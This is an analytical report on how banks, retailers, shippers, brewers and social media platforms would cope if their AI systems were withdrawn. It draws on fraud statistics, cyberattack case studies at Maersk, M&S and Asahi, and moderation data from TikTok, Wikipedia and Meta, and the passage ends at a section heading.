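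British banks stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud in 2025, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the banking trade body. They prevented £1.33 billion of card fraud and lost £595 million, or 5.7p for every £100 spent on cards. If all of that prevention had failed, losses would have more than tripled, to about 18p per £100. PINs, passcodes and fixed rules would still work without AI, so losses from the same attempts would be lower than that. However, criminals would probably try more often once they noticed the weaker screening. A loss of 18p per £100 would be expensive for banks, but not large enough to end card payments.

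### When the bank can't answer

Card networks already approve payments on a bank's behalf when its systems are down. The Nilson Report's *Visa Adds Artificial Intelligence to Stand-In Processing* notes that this service is as old as Visa's network. Each bank sets rules in advance, such as how many payments a card may make, and the network applies them.

Stand-in rules work badly because banks write them too cautiously. Visa's technical article *Smarter STIP* reports that the rules approved 67 per cent of payments, while banks approved 93 per cent when they were available. Visa counts about 101 million payments a year during outages, so the rules decline about 26 million payments a year that the banks would have accepted. When a Canadian payment processor was down for eight hours in February 2019, stand-in processing declined all 600,000 payments.

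In October 2020 Visa introduced a deep-learning model that approves or declines payments when a bank's own system is down, by imitating that bank's past decisions. The model agrees with the banks more than 95 per cent of the time, but a program that approved everything would agree with them about 93 per cent of the time. Better evidence comes from an outage at a European bank, during which the model raised approvals of remote payments by more than 30 per cent. Mastercard also offers AI for these stand-in decisions. Banks that use such services now have AI as their fallback, so a general withdrawal would remove both the fallback and their own fraud models. These banks would need to rewrite their old rules before relying on them again, and could start by approving small payments by default.

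Losing AI is still a milder problem than losing the connection to a customer's bank, because the bank would be online and could see their balance. Visa says that suspected fraud causes only a small portion of declines and that most come from spending limits or lack of money. A bank without its fraud model would therefore decide most payments as before.

Shops also have fallbacks that need no connection. A floor limit lets a shop accept card payments up to a set amount without asking the bank. Before electronic terminals were common, a cashier pressed the card's raised digits onto a paper voucher, had the customer sign it and sent it to the bank. Many newer cards have flat numbers, which the cashier would have to copy by hand. The cashier would also need a printed list of stolen cards to tell them from good ones. Cash needs no approval, but people need working cash machines and shops that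 accept it. PaySpace Magazine's *Riksbank prioritises offline payments in contingency planning* reports that the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, wants the government to oblige shops to take cash for essential goods.

### Sweden's offline cards

Swedes use little cash, so the Riksbank has also arranged for cards to work without a connection. The scheme began on 1 July 2026, according to the Riksbank's *Offline card payments* (2026). It covers food, medicines and fuel at staffed petrol stations during disruptions of up to seven days. Visa, Mastercard, seven card issuers, four acquirers and representatives of the main grocery, pharmacy and fuel businesses have joined.

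The shop's terminal first tries to reach the bank. If it can't, the customer inserts the card and enters the PIN, and the chip approves the payment. The terminal stores the payment and sends it to the acquirer when the connection returns. Under Riksbank's *Increased possibilities to make offline card payments in Sweden* (2025), the agreement behind the scheme, the networks should let shops accept at least SEK 2,000 (roughly €200) per purchase at the issuer's risk. The chip also caps total offline spending. The cap should cover at least a week's essential shopping for a household, and the total resets after the next online approval.

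Under the scheme, contactless and phone payments don't work offline, so the Riksbank asks households to keep a physical card and its PIN to hand. A card's chip has no access to the account balance, so it may approve spending that overdraws the account. Banks therefore leave out customers who can't have an overdraft, mostly people under 18. Cards from before July may have lower limits until the bank updates or replaces them. The Riksbank is also studying an offline version of Swish, Sweden's mobile payment service. Iceland's central bank chose the same start date for a similar scheme, with up to 50,000 krónur per card, according to RegAlert's *Offline card payments* (2026).

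The Riksbank was preparing for broken data links, cyberattacks and war rather than the loss of AI, but offline payments also go through without a fraud score. Losses stay small because a thief needs both the card and the PIN and can spend only a fixed amount. British figures suggest that this protection wouldn't cover most card fraud. In 2025, purchases with stolen card details but no card made up 71 per cent of UK card fraud by value and 85 per cent by number, while counterfeit cards made up less than 1 per cent. If a country withdrew AI, people could keep using chip and PIN in shops much as before. Online shopping would need new restrictions, which would most affect people who can't easily get to a shop.

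### A million payments and a hundred analysts

Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 online card payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its 100 analysts each take six minutes to check a payment, so each can check 80 in an eight-hour day. Together they can check 8,000 payments a day, or 0.8 per cent of the total. Checking every payment would take 12,500 analysts.

If the analysts pick payments at random, they find 8 frauds. If fixed rules select payments among which fraud is twenty times as common, they find

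8,000 × 0.1 per cent × 20 = 160

This optimistically assumes that analysts recognise every fraud they review. The other 840 frauds succeed, and analysts also check payments from 7,840 honest customers. Each additional analyst would catch fewer frauds than the last, because the rules select the most suspicious payments first.

The average loss per case of UK card fraud is £158, so the 160 frauds amount to about £25,000 a day. A hundred analysts might cost £20,000 a day, so the checks barely pay for themselves. Random checks would save £1,264 a day and are not worth doing.

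A payment limit saves more. Suppose 900 of the frauds are for £50 and 100 are for £1,130, so the average is still £158. If the bank caps online spending at £100 a day for each card, the small frauds stay at £50 and the large ones shrink to £100, so the average falls to £55. The bank could also ask shops to wait a day before sending out another 92,000 orders that look somewhat risky, while it texts the cardholders to ask whether the purchases are theirs. If those orders contain 340 frauds and half of the victims reply in time, this stops 170 of them.

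| What the bank does, each step added to the one above, except that rules replace random checks | Frauds that succeed | Average loss | Loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | £158 | £158,000 |
| Checks 8,000 payments at random | 992 | £158 | £156,700 |
| Checks the 8,000 that rules select | 840 | £158 | £132,700 |
| Caps each card at £100 a day | 840 | £55 | £46,200 |
| Holds 92,000 more orders for a day | 670 | £55 | £36,900 |

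Most of the saving comes from the cap, but if one honest payment in twenty is for more than £100, about 50,000 customers a day would have to pay another way, perhaps by going to a shop with their card and PIN. The cap also has to apply to a card's total spending, since a thief could otherwise replace one purchase of £1,130 with twelve of £95. The running total on the Swedish chips prevents the same trick.

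The delay is not worthwhile here. It saves the bank about £9,400 a day but holds up some 91,700 honest orders for an extra day, a saving of about 10p per delayed order. Delay makes more sense for bank transfers, where the sums are larger. In Britain, when criminals trick people into sending money themselves, the average loss is about £2,300 per case.

### Holding a transfer for four days

In Britain those tricks are called authorised push payment fraud, because the victim authorises the payment. A passcode doesn't help, since the real customer enters it. A fraud model may flag a transfer as out of character, but somebody usually has to ask the customer why they are sending it. British transfers normally arrive within seconds, which leaves no time for that conversation.

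HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) gave banks more time to check suspicious transfers. A bank must normally deliver a transfer by the end of the first business day after it receives the order. Since 30 October 2024, it may take until the end of the fourth if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the customer. It must establish those grounds, and tell the customer about the delay and the reason for it, by the end of the first business day. It may use the delay only to contact the customer or others who could help it decide whether to make the transfer. The rule covers sterling transfers within the UK and excludes card payments that start with the shop's request.

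When a bank delays a payment, it has to cover the resulting interest and charges, such as a late fee on a credit card. It does not have to cover wider losses, such as an investment that the customer missed, according to *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) from the FCA, Britain's financial regulator. The person waiting for the money may also lose out, but the rule does not entitle them to compensation.

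Banks have a financial incentive to hold too many transfers. Under rules from October 2024, they must refund most fraud victims for losses of up to £85,000, and in the first year they refunded 88 per cent of the money covered. A bank may have to pay thousands of pounds if it lets a fraud through, but only a late fee if it holds an honest transfer. To limit unnecessary holds, the FCA tells banks that an unusual payment is not necessarily suspicious and expects them to record each delay and its outcome.

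The number of cases looks manageable for people if screening works as it does today. RPC's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), a review by the committee that checks the government's cost estimates, gives a range of 2.7 million to 16.4 million payments that might raise a fraud alert, apparently over a year. The government's best estimate, which is based on today's screening, is equivalent to 0.12 per cent of all payments, or about 22,000 a day. At half an hour each, 1,400 people on duty could handle them for the whole country. If fixed rules raised ten times as many alerts, the work would need 14,000 people.

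Under the present rule, a bank needs objective grounds to suspect each payment that it holds for longer than the normal period, so it could not hold every large transfer for four days just because it had lost its fraud model. The government could allow a general hold on, for example, first payments above £1,000 to a new recipient. That would be a crude form of rationing by time, and it would delay house buyers and small firms. The RPC notes that delays may affect small businesses more, and the existing rule's estimated net benefit of £87.7 million does not include the cost of delays to honest payments.

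Some evidence suggests that having more time helps recover stolen money. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes a team that asks banks to freeze stolen money before criminals move it on. In 2025 the team handled 3,900 cases and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58 per cent. One couple had wired more than $449,000 for a house to a criminal impersonating their lawyers. Their own bank and lawyers had failed to stop the transfer, but the whole sum was still in the recipient's account when the FBI team called. The team's cases are not typical, since they averaged nearly $300,000 each and victims had to report them quickly. A hold would keep the money in place even for people who take a day to realise what has happened.

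British bank branches also screen payments in person. Under the Banking Protocol, staff who think a customer is being defrauded call the police. In April 2025 two customers asked for £15,000 for roofers who had followed them to the branch and were waiting outside. Police arrested the roofers. UK Finance credits the scheme with preventing £58.8 million of theft in 2025 through about 12,000 calls, or nearly £4,900 a call. That is much less than the £576 million that victims lost to authorised fraud, partly because few people now make transfers in a branch.

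### If criminals keep their AI

If a government ordered banks to stop using AI, criminals could keep using it by running models on their own computers or buying access abroad. Banks would then have to rely on human-speed checks to catch fraud produced at machine speed, and customers might be worse off than if neither side had ever had AI.

AI's measured share of fraud is still small. The FBI first counted AI-related complaints separately in 2025, and recorded 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million out of a total of $20.9 billion, or about 4 per cent. The FBI acknowledges that the true figure may be higher, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Victims often can't tell whether a message, photograph or voice came from a machine. The tools have also improved since 2025.

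Two other sources suggest that attacks are growing. In June 2026 an Indian government agency warned that criminals persuade people to blink or turn their heads on camera, then use the recordings to make deepfakes that pass banks' identity checks, according to The Pioneer's *Centre warns of AI-driven cyber fraud threats targeting financial systems, issues advisory* (2026). BioCatch, a fraud-detection company, reports in a foreword to UK Finance's review that scam attempts at nine British financial institutions rose by 62 per cent in 2025. The company benefits if the threat looks serious, and it doesn't say how much of the rise was due to AI.

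If criminals used AI to make three times as many attempts on the example bank, analysts would find three times as many frauds, because fraud would be three times as common among the payments they check. With all the measures in the table, the bank would lose about £111,000 a day, less than the £158,000 it would lose with no defences against today's number of attempts. But AI could also help criminals find out what the rules look for. If fraud were only five times as common among the selected payments, and the delay stopped nothing, the daily loss would rise to about £158,000. The £100 cap would work as before, because it doesn't depend on recognising fraud.

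Chip and PIN would also still work fairly well, because a fraudster can't copy the chip in somebody's card by cloning a voice, though a cloned voice may help them persuade the owner to hand the card over. Delaying payments helps against convincing impersonation. If a mother gets a call in her daughter's voice asking for £3,000, a two-day hold on the payment gives her time to ring her daughter.

Delaying payments helps people much less when they have believed a lie for months. Victims of romance scams in Britain make 9.7 payments on average, and many would wait for each one to go through. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78 per cent did not know that they were being cheated. It estimates that its calls saved them $226 million, or about $60,000 each. A hold gives someone time to make such a call, but a bank would need staff able to persuade customers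 who don't want to listen. Because victims often pay repeatedly, staff would have several chances to persuade them.

Criminals could also target the staff who phone customers to confirm payments. They could use automated voices to fill a bank's phone lines, as attackers filled those of Ukrainian power companies in 2015, or to pose as customers and confirm fraudulent transfers. Banks could reduce the risk of impersonation by calling the number on file and never accepting confirmation from an incoming call. They would still need enough lines and staff for honest customers whose payments they had held.

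Caps on each card do little against a criminal who has many cards. Fraud was already shifting toward smaller, more frequent thefts before any withdrawal of AI. Between 2016 and 2025, the average remote-purchase fraud in Britain fell from £300 to £132, while the number of cases more than doubled. Banks refund nearly all victims, but every case still requires a phone call and a new card. If AI made small thefts much easier to carry out, the backlog of refunds could become a bigger problem for the bank than the money lost.

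Criminals also use false identities to open accounts that receive stolen money. Limits on payments don't stop that, but banks could cap what a new account may receive, or open accounts only in branches, where a clerk can compare a face with a passport. Requiring a branch visit would be slow and inconvenient, especially in places that have lost their branches. But customers open accounts far less often than they make payments, so staff could check identities at human speed.

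## Freight, warehouses and shops

Unlike a bank approving card payments, a shop can keep selling the goods on its shelves while staff work out what to order next. That works for a few hours with sandwiches and for weeks with tinned soup. Cyberattacks disrupted the shipping line Maersk in 2017, and the retailer Marks and Spencer and the brewer Asahi in 2025. All three kept trading while people did by hand much of what computers had done. The attacks disabled far more than AI, but the companies' competitors still had working computers.

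### Maersk's containers

On 27 June 2017 the NotPetya virus spread through the network of Maersk, the Danish company that carried about one in seven of the world's shipping containers. Staff took bookings over WhatsApp and personal email. Online booking returned after three days (Smith, 2017, *World's Biggest Shipper Back Online After Massive Cyberattack*).

Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said that the company lost only 20 per cent of its volume and handled the other 80 per cent manually, according to Ti Insight, a logistics research firm. He also said that staff reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, which would normally take six months. Deloitte's *Delivering sustainable transformation* gives the time as five weeks and puts the consultancy's contribution at more than 130 people. They were rebuilding computers, so their number doesn't show how many extra people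 were needed to move cargo by hand.

Maersk's results fit the longer estimate better. Its volumes fell by 2.5 per cent in the third quarter while global container traffic grew by 5 per cent, according to the company's statement in CILT(UK)'s *A.P. Møller*. If Maersk would otherwise have grown with the market, it lost about 7 per cent of the quarter's cargo, equivalent to a 20 per cent drop for nearly five weeks. The attack cost $250 million to $300 million, mainly in July and August, and Maersk expected no effect in the fourth quarter, according to Fox Business' *Maersk Slides to 3Q Net Loss After Booking Impairment Charge*.

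Container shipping is easier to run at human speed than most businesses. Ships sail fixed routes on published timetables, voyages often take weeks, and one booking can cover hundreds of containers, so staff make few decisions per tonne of cargo.

### Food and clothes at Marks and Spencer

In April 2025, hackers disrupted food and clothing sales at the British retailer Marks and Spencer (M&S). The company suspended online clothing orders for seven weeks, according to Retail Gazette's *Marks & Spencer expects return to profit growth after cyber attack* (2026). Its shops stayed open, but some had gaps on the food shelves. Grocery Gazette's *M&S delivers strong profits but warns of £300m cyber hit* (2025) reported that M&S withdrew several meal deals, which are hard to sell in a shortage because every item must be in stock. Staff ran food logistics by hand, which added to waste and delivery costs,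 according to ShelfLife's *M&S hit with £300m loss following cyber attack* (2025).

Delay cost Marks & Spencer (M&S) far more on clothes than on food, even though clothes don't spoil. Its *Preliminary Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026) show that operating profit fell from £492 million to £445 million in food, and from £478 million to £213 million in fashion, home and beauty. Summer clothes that arrived late, or that nobody could buy online, became surplus stock, which M&S sold off at reduced prices months after the systems were back.

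M&S had forecast a loss of about £300 million from the attack, before insurance. Its adjusted profit before tax fell by £210 million even with a £100 million insurance payment, so without the payment it would have fallen by about £310 million, though higher taxes and other costs probably account for part of that. M&S also had £131 million of costs tied to the attack that are not included in that fall. It aimed to have online shopping back to normal by August 2025, but in May 2026 it was still reporting that the attack had left some clothes hard to find.

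### Super Dry first

Asahi makes Super Dry, Japan's bestselling beer, and has about 40 per cent of the country's beer market. Early on 29 September 2025, ransomware encrypted several of its servers, and Asahi shut down all the systems in its main data centre to contain the attack. Drinks Intel reported that the attack did not directly affect the breweries' production systems, but many breweries stopped because nobody could process orders or ship the beer.

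Asahi employees took orders by telephone or wrote them down on visits to customers, then faxed shipping instructions, according to The Independent's *Asahi forced to take orders by fax*. At first they took no further alcohol orders so that the first batch could go out, according to Campbell and Okasaka of Reuters. Asahi also postponed 12 new products indefinitely. The dates below come partly from Asahi Group Holdings' *Measures to Prevent Recurrence of System Disruption by a Cyberattack* (2026).

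| Date | What Asahi could supply |
|---|---|
| 29 September 2025 | Ordering and shipping stop |
| 1 October | Staff start processing orders for some products by hand |
| 2–3 October | Six breweries restart, making only Super Dry, and the first beer orders processed by hand go out |
| 15 October | Shipments of 16 more products resume, including non-alcoholic beer and a whisky |
| 2–3 December | Electronic ordering returns |
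| February 2026 | Delivery times are back to normal |
| April 2026 | All products are shipping again |

Concentrating on Super Dry worked well for a month. Asahi's beer sales in October were more than 90 per cent of the previous October's (Mathieu, 2025, *Asahi beer sales recover partially after cyberattack halted shipments*). Beer revenue for October to December was only in the low 80s as a percentage of the year before, so the later months must have been worse. One likely reason is that December brings 12 per cent of Super Dry's annual sales, compared with 8 per cent in an average month. A manual process that can ship 90 per cent of an average month's beer can meet only about 62 per cent of December's demand. Electronic ordering came back just as the peak began, but deliveries were still slower than usual.

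Insurance Journal (2025) quoted an Asahi spokesperson in November as saying shipments were at 10 per cent of normal. Given Asahi's revenue, that can't be true of the whole company, but it may have been true for some customers. A wholesaler told the BBC in October that he was getting 10 to 20 per cent of his usual supply, and a restaurant owner with four bottles of Super Dry left said her supplier was keeping most of its stock for bigger customers (BBC's *How hackers forced brewing giant Asahi back to pen and paper*).

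Taking orders by hand favours big customers, even if nobody intends it. If writing down an order takes ten minutes whatever its size, a clerk who takes an order for 500 cases of beer moves fifty times as much as one who takes an order for ten. The quickest way to raise throughput is therefore to serve supermarket chains and neglect corner shops. That is tolerable for beer, but a medicine wholesaler doing the same would leave village pharmacies without stock.

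Fax also needs a machine at both ends. Newsweek's *Is beer the answer to AI cyberattacks?* (2026) cites surveys in which the share of Japanese people using fax at work fell from 49.7 per cent in the 2020 financial year to 37.9 per cent in 2025, so fax as a fallback would reach fewer customers each year.

The attack cost Asahi just under ¥40 billion, or 1.4 per cent of its annual revenue. About ¥20 billion was lost profit on sales and about ¥17 billion was recovery costs and other one-off losses, according to 生田 (2026), *〈あの時アサヒに何が〉400億円サイバー被害の教訓*.

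### Why slow ordering empties shelves

Supermarkets reorder most goods automatically. For each product, the software calculates

order = expected sales + safety stock − goods already in the shop or on their way

Safety stock is extra stock that covers unexpected demand. Only expected sales need a forecast, and the rest is arithmetic. Retailers keep stocks small because goods tie up money and space, and fresh food spoils. Small stocks mean frequent deliveries. Depots give lorries fixed arrival times because they have nowhere to put a load that comes early. An order sent after the depot's deadline usually misses that day's lorry.

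If a shop holds S days of stock and deliveries fall to a share m of normal sales, the shelf is empty after

S ÷ (1 − m) days

A shop with five days of beer in stock runs out in about six days if deliveries fall to 15 per cent of normal, and in 25 days if they fall to 80 per cent. With twenty days of stock and deliveries at 80 per cent, it would last 100 days. Stock therefore helps a company most when its manual process is already fairly good.

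Staff can order stock by hand, but it is slow. If a supermarket reorders 5,000 products every day and each one takes ten seconds, the work takes nearly 14 hours. If staff start at nine and the depot needs the order by noon, every shop in the chain needs five people on the job.

### Larger stocks, fewer products and fixed rounds

Halving the range cuts the work to seven hours, and then ordering only every second day cuts it to three and a half, which one person can do in a morning. Retailers also trim ranges for commercial reasons. M&S, for example, removed 9 per cent of its womenswear options for spring and summer.

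Ordering less often takes more space. If a product sells 100 units a day with a standard deviation of 20, and the shop keeps two standard deviations of safety stock, the amount on the shelf after a delivery that has to last d days is

100 × d + 2 × 20 × √d

That is 140 units for one day and 257 for two, or 84 per cent more. Dropping half the products wouldn't free much of this space if customers bought the remaining ones instead. M&S had little spare space even in normal times, because growing food sales had forced it to use temporary warehouses and deliver from more distant depots. Milk and salad would need daily orders in any case, but ordering a thousand fresh products takes less than three hours.

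Fixed delivery rounds remove another daily decision. A lorry with ten shops to visit can take them in more than 3.6 million different orders, and software picks a good one each day. With a fixed round, a planner chooses the order once and the driver learns the route. But the lorry leaves at the same time whether or not it is full. If lorries ran 70 per cent full instead of 90, a company would need 29 per cent more trips to move the same goods, and more drivers. Maersk's ships already ran on fixed schedules, which helps to explain how people kept so much of the cargo moving.

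### What AI does in shops and warehouses

Asahi lost electronic ordering, email and stock records together, all of which a company that lost only its AI would keep. M&S describes its use of AI as selective, naming pricing, waste reduction and personalised offers.

| Task | What AI adds in 2025 and 2026 | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting sales | Predictions for each product and shop, using weather, promotions and past sales | Averages of recent weeks, adjusted by a planner |
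| Reordering | The forecast that goes into the formula | The same formula with a simpler forecast |
| Planning routes | Better estimates of traffic and delivery times | Established optimisation software, or fixed rounds |
| Discounting | The size and timing of price cuts | Shop staff with a simple rule |
| Running warehouses | Directing robots and recognising items | Fixed traffic rules for the robots, or people, if the building allows it |

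A worse forecast costs a shop more for food that spoils. Suppose a shop sells an average of 100 sandwiches a day and AI predicts sales with a standard error of 15. If the shop stocks 130, it has about 30 left over on an average day and runs out on about 8 days a year. If a simpler method has a standard error of 20, the shop can still stay open, either by stocking 140 and throwing away a third more, or by stocking 130 and running out on about 24 days a year.

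Warehouses are a harder case. In 2025 Amazon introduced DeepFleet, an AI model that directs warehouse robots, and expected it to cut their travel time by 10 per cent. Going back to older traffic software would lose little beyond that gain. But if an order to withdraw AI also covered the vision systems that let robots recognise what they are picking up, some warehouses might stop. People can't easily replace the robots in a building that stores goods in tall, dense stacks with no aisles to walk down. Forecasting is a degradable dependency in Shelby's terms, and a warehouse of this kind may be an irreducible one. M&S expects an automated clothing warehouse in Lichfield to start filling orders in 2027, so the company will need a plan for running it without its machines.

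### When every company slows down at once

Customers of all three companies could go elsewhere. A fifth of Maersk's cargo was less than 3 per cent of the world's container traffic, so rivals could have carried it by taking on about 3 per cent more cargo. M&S has 4.1 per cent of British grocery spending, so even if it had sold no food at all, other shops could have made up for it by selling about 4 per cent more.

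Asahi is the most revealing case, because its share was too large for rivals to replace quickly. With 40 per cent of the market gone, the others would have had to raise output by two-thirds. Instead, although their own computers were working, the extra orders led them to ration their customers. *Asahi Resumes Beer Supplies in Japan After Crippling Hack* (Matsuyama and Hasebe, 2025) reports that Sapporo restricted deliveries to restaurants from 3 October, Kirin said it would adjust its own from 9 October, and Suntory limited some products. Later that month, Suntory decided to drop 13 of its 18 winter gift sets and Sapporo 10 of its own to protect supplies of their regular beers, according to *Suntory, Sapporo to Halt Gift Beer Sales after Hack on Asahi* (Jiji Press, 2025).

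Over the quarter, Asahi's shortfall of nearly a fifth came to about 7 per cent of the Japanese beer market before rivals made up any of it. If every brewer lost AI on the same day and shipped 7 per cent less, the country would be just as short of beer, and no rival could make up the shortfall. Each company would probably lose less than Asahi did, because electronic ordering would still work, but the sector as a whole could still be worse off.

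The companies' own figures are a poor measure of that harm. Part of Asahi's loss was a gain for Kirin, which overtook it in retail beer sales in October. Rivals replaced Asahi's taps and glasses in bars, which makes it harder for Asahi to win those customers back. If all brewers lost AI at once, they would have less reason to fear losing customers to each other, so their accounts might look better than Asahi's even while drinkers went without beer.

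A failure at a shared supplier can have the same result without any ban. An attack on Askul, its delivery partner, forced the Japanese retailer Muji to suspend its online shop in October 2025. In October 2026 the logistics arm of Nissui, a large food company, could neither receive nor ship frozen food after hackers broke into an outside data centre (テレ朝NEWS's *食品大手ニッスイ グループ会社への不正アクセスで入荷・出荷できず* (2026)).

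Shortages also distort orders. A shop that expects to receive half of what it asks for may ask for double, and a supplier without a good forecast can't easily tell the inflated order from real demand. Suppliers could limit every customer, from corner shops to supermarket chains, to the same percentage of last year's purchases, which takes one multiplication per customer. A government might set the ration instead, as some have done with electricity.

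## Content moderation

Content moderation means finding posts that break the law or a site's rules, then removing them, hiding them or suspending the accounts behind them. On the largest sites, machines do most of this work. Without AI, people could take over much of the judging, but they could not search every post for the few that need judging. A social media company can reduce its workload by publishing fewer posts or checking fewer of them, without causing the shortages that would follow if a supermarket or brewer cut back.

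### Searching and judging

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain each removal or restriction to the user and send a copy to a public database. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* shows 3.8 billion decisions over 180 days, of which platforms marked 43 per cent as fully automated. Most of the decisions have little to do with social media. Maynard, in *DSA statements of reasons*, found that Google Shopping accounts for the large majority, almost all of them removals of product listings.

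For social media alone, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, counted 630 million moderation decisions by eight large platforms in the second half of 2025, or 3.4 million a day. It is hard to establish how many of these were automated. TikTok marked 91 per cent of its decisions as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none, although Meta, which owns both, described extensive automation in its separate reports under the same law. X marked practically all of its decisions as made by people on the day the post appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible.

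TikTok is the clearest example of how moderation is divided between people and automated systems. It removed about 104 million items in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1 per cent of them without human review, according to Social Media Today (2026). It had 3,738 moderators for the EU, down from 6,354 in October 2024. If they worked five days a week and had to judge every removal themselves, each moderator would handle about 215 a day, with a little over two minutes per item. This would leave no time for appeals or for posts that turned out to be harmless, but a larger staff could do the work.

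Searching is a much bigger job. According to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*, TikTok removed 175 million videos worldwide in three months, about 0.5 per cent of uploads. That implies about 380 million uploads a day. A moderator who spent 30 seconds on each video would get through 960 in eight hours, so TikTok would need nearly 400,000 moderators working each day to look at every video once.

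Automated systems also miss many rule-breaking posts. Platforms have to report their systems' precision (the share of removals that were right) and recall (the share of rule-breaking posts that the systems caught). Facebook reported 96 per cent precision and 52 per cent recall, so by its own figures its AI missed nearly half of the rule-breaking posts. YouTube reported 0.15 per cent recall for users' videos and comments, but this probably reflects how it filled in the form more than how well its systems work.

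### Wikipedia without its bot

The closest thing to an experiment on losing AI moderation comes from Wikipedia, where anyone can edit an article and the change appears at once. On the English-language site, a program called ClueBot NG uses machine learning to find and undo vandalism. In the first half of 2011 it stopped working four times, for between several days and several weeks. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) compared how quickly vandalism and other unwanted edits were removed with and without the bot.

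The median time to undo an edit on Wikipedia nearly doubled during four outages of an anti-vandalism bot. The bot usually made most of its corrections within a minute of the edit, and no other tool made those early corrections in its place, according to The Signpost's *Recent research* (2013), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper. People undid a smaller share of edits than usual during the outages, but they caught up later, and the final share was the same as usual. The outage dates were not randomly assigned, but a coincidental wave of vandalism is unlikely to explain the results across four separate outages.

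A doubled median correction time may understate the harm, because the number of readers who see a false claim depends mostly on the slowest corrections and the busiest pages. A libel that stays on a popular article for a week can reach more people than a thousand obscene jokes that are each removed after five minutes.

Volunteers could catch up partly because they were already doing much of the work. Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG*, the bot's own page, gives a catch rate of about 40 per cent of vandalism at one setting and 55 per cent at an older, less cautious one. Without the bot, people had about 1.7 to 2.2 times as much vandalism to deal with. If TikTok's EU moderators had to take over the removals now left to machines, they would have to make 17 times as many as they do now.

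Wikipedia's design also helped. Every edit appears in a public list, the site keeps all earlier versions of an article, and any reader can restore one in a few seconds. Volunteers had lost one AI system but probably still had other software that ranked edits by how suspicious they looked. The volume was also manageable. *ORES* (Halfaker and Geiger, 2019), a paper on a later Wikipedia scoring service, estimates that people checking ten edits a minute would need 483 hours a day to review the 290,000 daily edits across all languages. A machine filter that sets aside the safest 90 per cent cuts this to 48 hours.

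Even 483 hours of work would take only about 240 volunteers working two hours each, and the site's English version alone has some 66,000 active editors a month. A video site has no comparable pool of unpaid reviewers. Its users see different posts, so a bad video may circulate for days among people who like it, and most of a post's views may come before anyone objects. Reviewers can reasonably catch up later on encyclopedia articles, but they have to act faster on a live broadcast of an assault.

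Fast moderation also caused problems on Wikipedia. Halfaker and Geiger describe how volunteers coped with rapid growth after 2005 by adopting tools and standard warning messages that made the site unwelcoming to beginners, and they link this to a steady decline in the number of editors. A site that relies on volunteers can lose future moderators if it treats newcomers' mistakes as vandalism.

### Meta's narrower search

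On 7 January 2025 Meta narrowed its automated searches. It would keep using them to find terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams, but for less serious violations it would generally wait until somebody reported a post. It also loosened its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender, and replaced its American fact-checkers with notes written by users. Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals had been mistakes.

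Meta has since reported fewer mistakes. It said in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had halved them in the United States, and in its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had cut them by more than 75 per cent. But the number of mistakes falls whenever Meta removes less, even if its judgement is no better. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a more useful measure, the share of removals that were correct. By mid-2026 this was about 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram worldwide.

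If 15 of every 100 removals were wrong before the change, a 75 per cent cut in mistakes would leave about four. If those four are 9 per cent of all removals, Meta now makes only about 42 removals for every 100 it made before. This estimate is rough because it mixes American and worldwide figures, but it suggests that most of the improvement came from removing less.

Meta reports the prevalence of harmful content, which is the share of all views that go to posts that break its rules. It said in May 2025 that prevalence was largely unchanged in most areas. One exception was violent and graphic content on Facebook, whose prevalence rose from 0.06–0.07 per cent in late 2024 to about 0.09 per cent in early 2025. By the second quarter of 2026 it was above 0.20 per cent. The table gives the later changes that Meta singled out, some of them from its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

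| What Meta measured | Change, as a share of views | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Violent content, Facebook, late 2025 | 0.19–0.20 to 0.15–0.16 per cent | It adjusted its detection technology |
| Nudity and sexual activity, Instagram, late 2025 | 0.06–0.07 to 0.09–0.11 per cent | Retrained reviewers labelled samples differently |
| Nudity and sexual activity, Facebook, first half of 2026 | 0.10–0.11 to 0.07–0.08 per cent | It used language models to close gaps |
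| Violent content, Facebook, first half of 2026 | 0.15–0.16 to 0.20–0.21 per cent | Real-world events |
| Violent content, Instagram, first half of 2026 | 0.09–0.10 to 0.14–0.15 per cent | Real-world events |

Meta did all the measuring, and in this table it credits its technology with both falls and blames labelling or world events for the rises. The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* quotes Meta giving the labelling explanation for earlier rises, including one in bullying on Facebook. Each explanation may be true, but if a change in training can move Instagram's nudity figure by half, we can't tell from these figures whether narrower searches did harm. Looser rules also lower prevalence directly, because a post that Meta now allows no longer counts as a violation, however upsetting it is. And because prevalence is an average over all views, it would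 hardly change if a few thousand people received far more abuse.

In March 2026 Meta said it would start using AI to help measure prevalence, but people can do this without AI. To measure a prevalence of 0.2 per cent to within 0.02 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, reviewers would have to label a random sample of about 192,000 views. At 30 seconds each, that is one day's work for 200 people, so an outside auditor could do it every quarter if Meta provided the sample.

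Meta did narrow the scope of its moderation and came through comfortably, but it kept its AI for the most serious violations. It is now handing more of the remaining work to newer models, which it says caught twice as much sexual solicitation as people did, with over 60 per cent fewer mistakes (Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*). If its human reviewers leave, Meta's dependency on AI will become harder to reverse, as with the bank in Shelby's example that can shrink its contact centre.

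### Spring 2020, when reviewers went home

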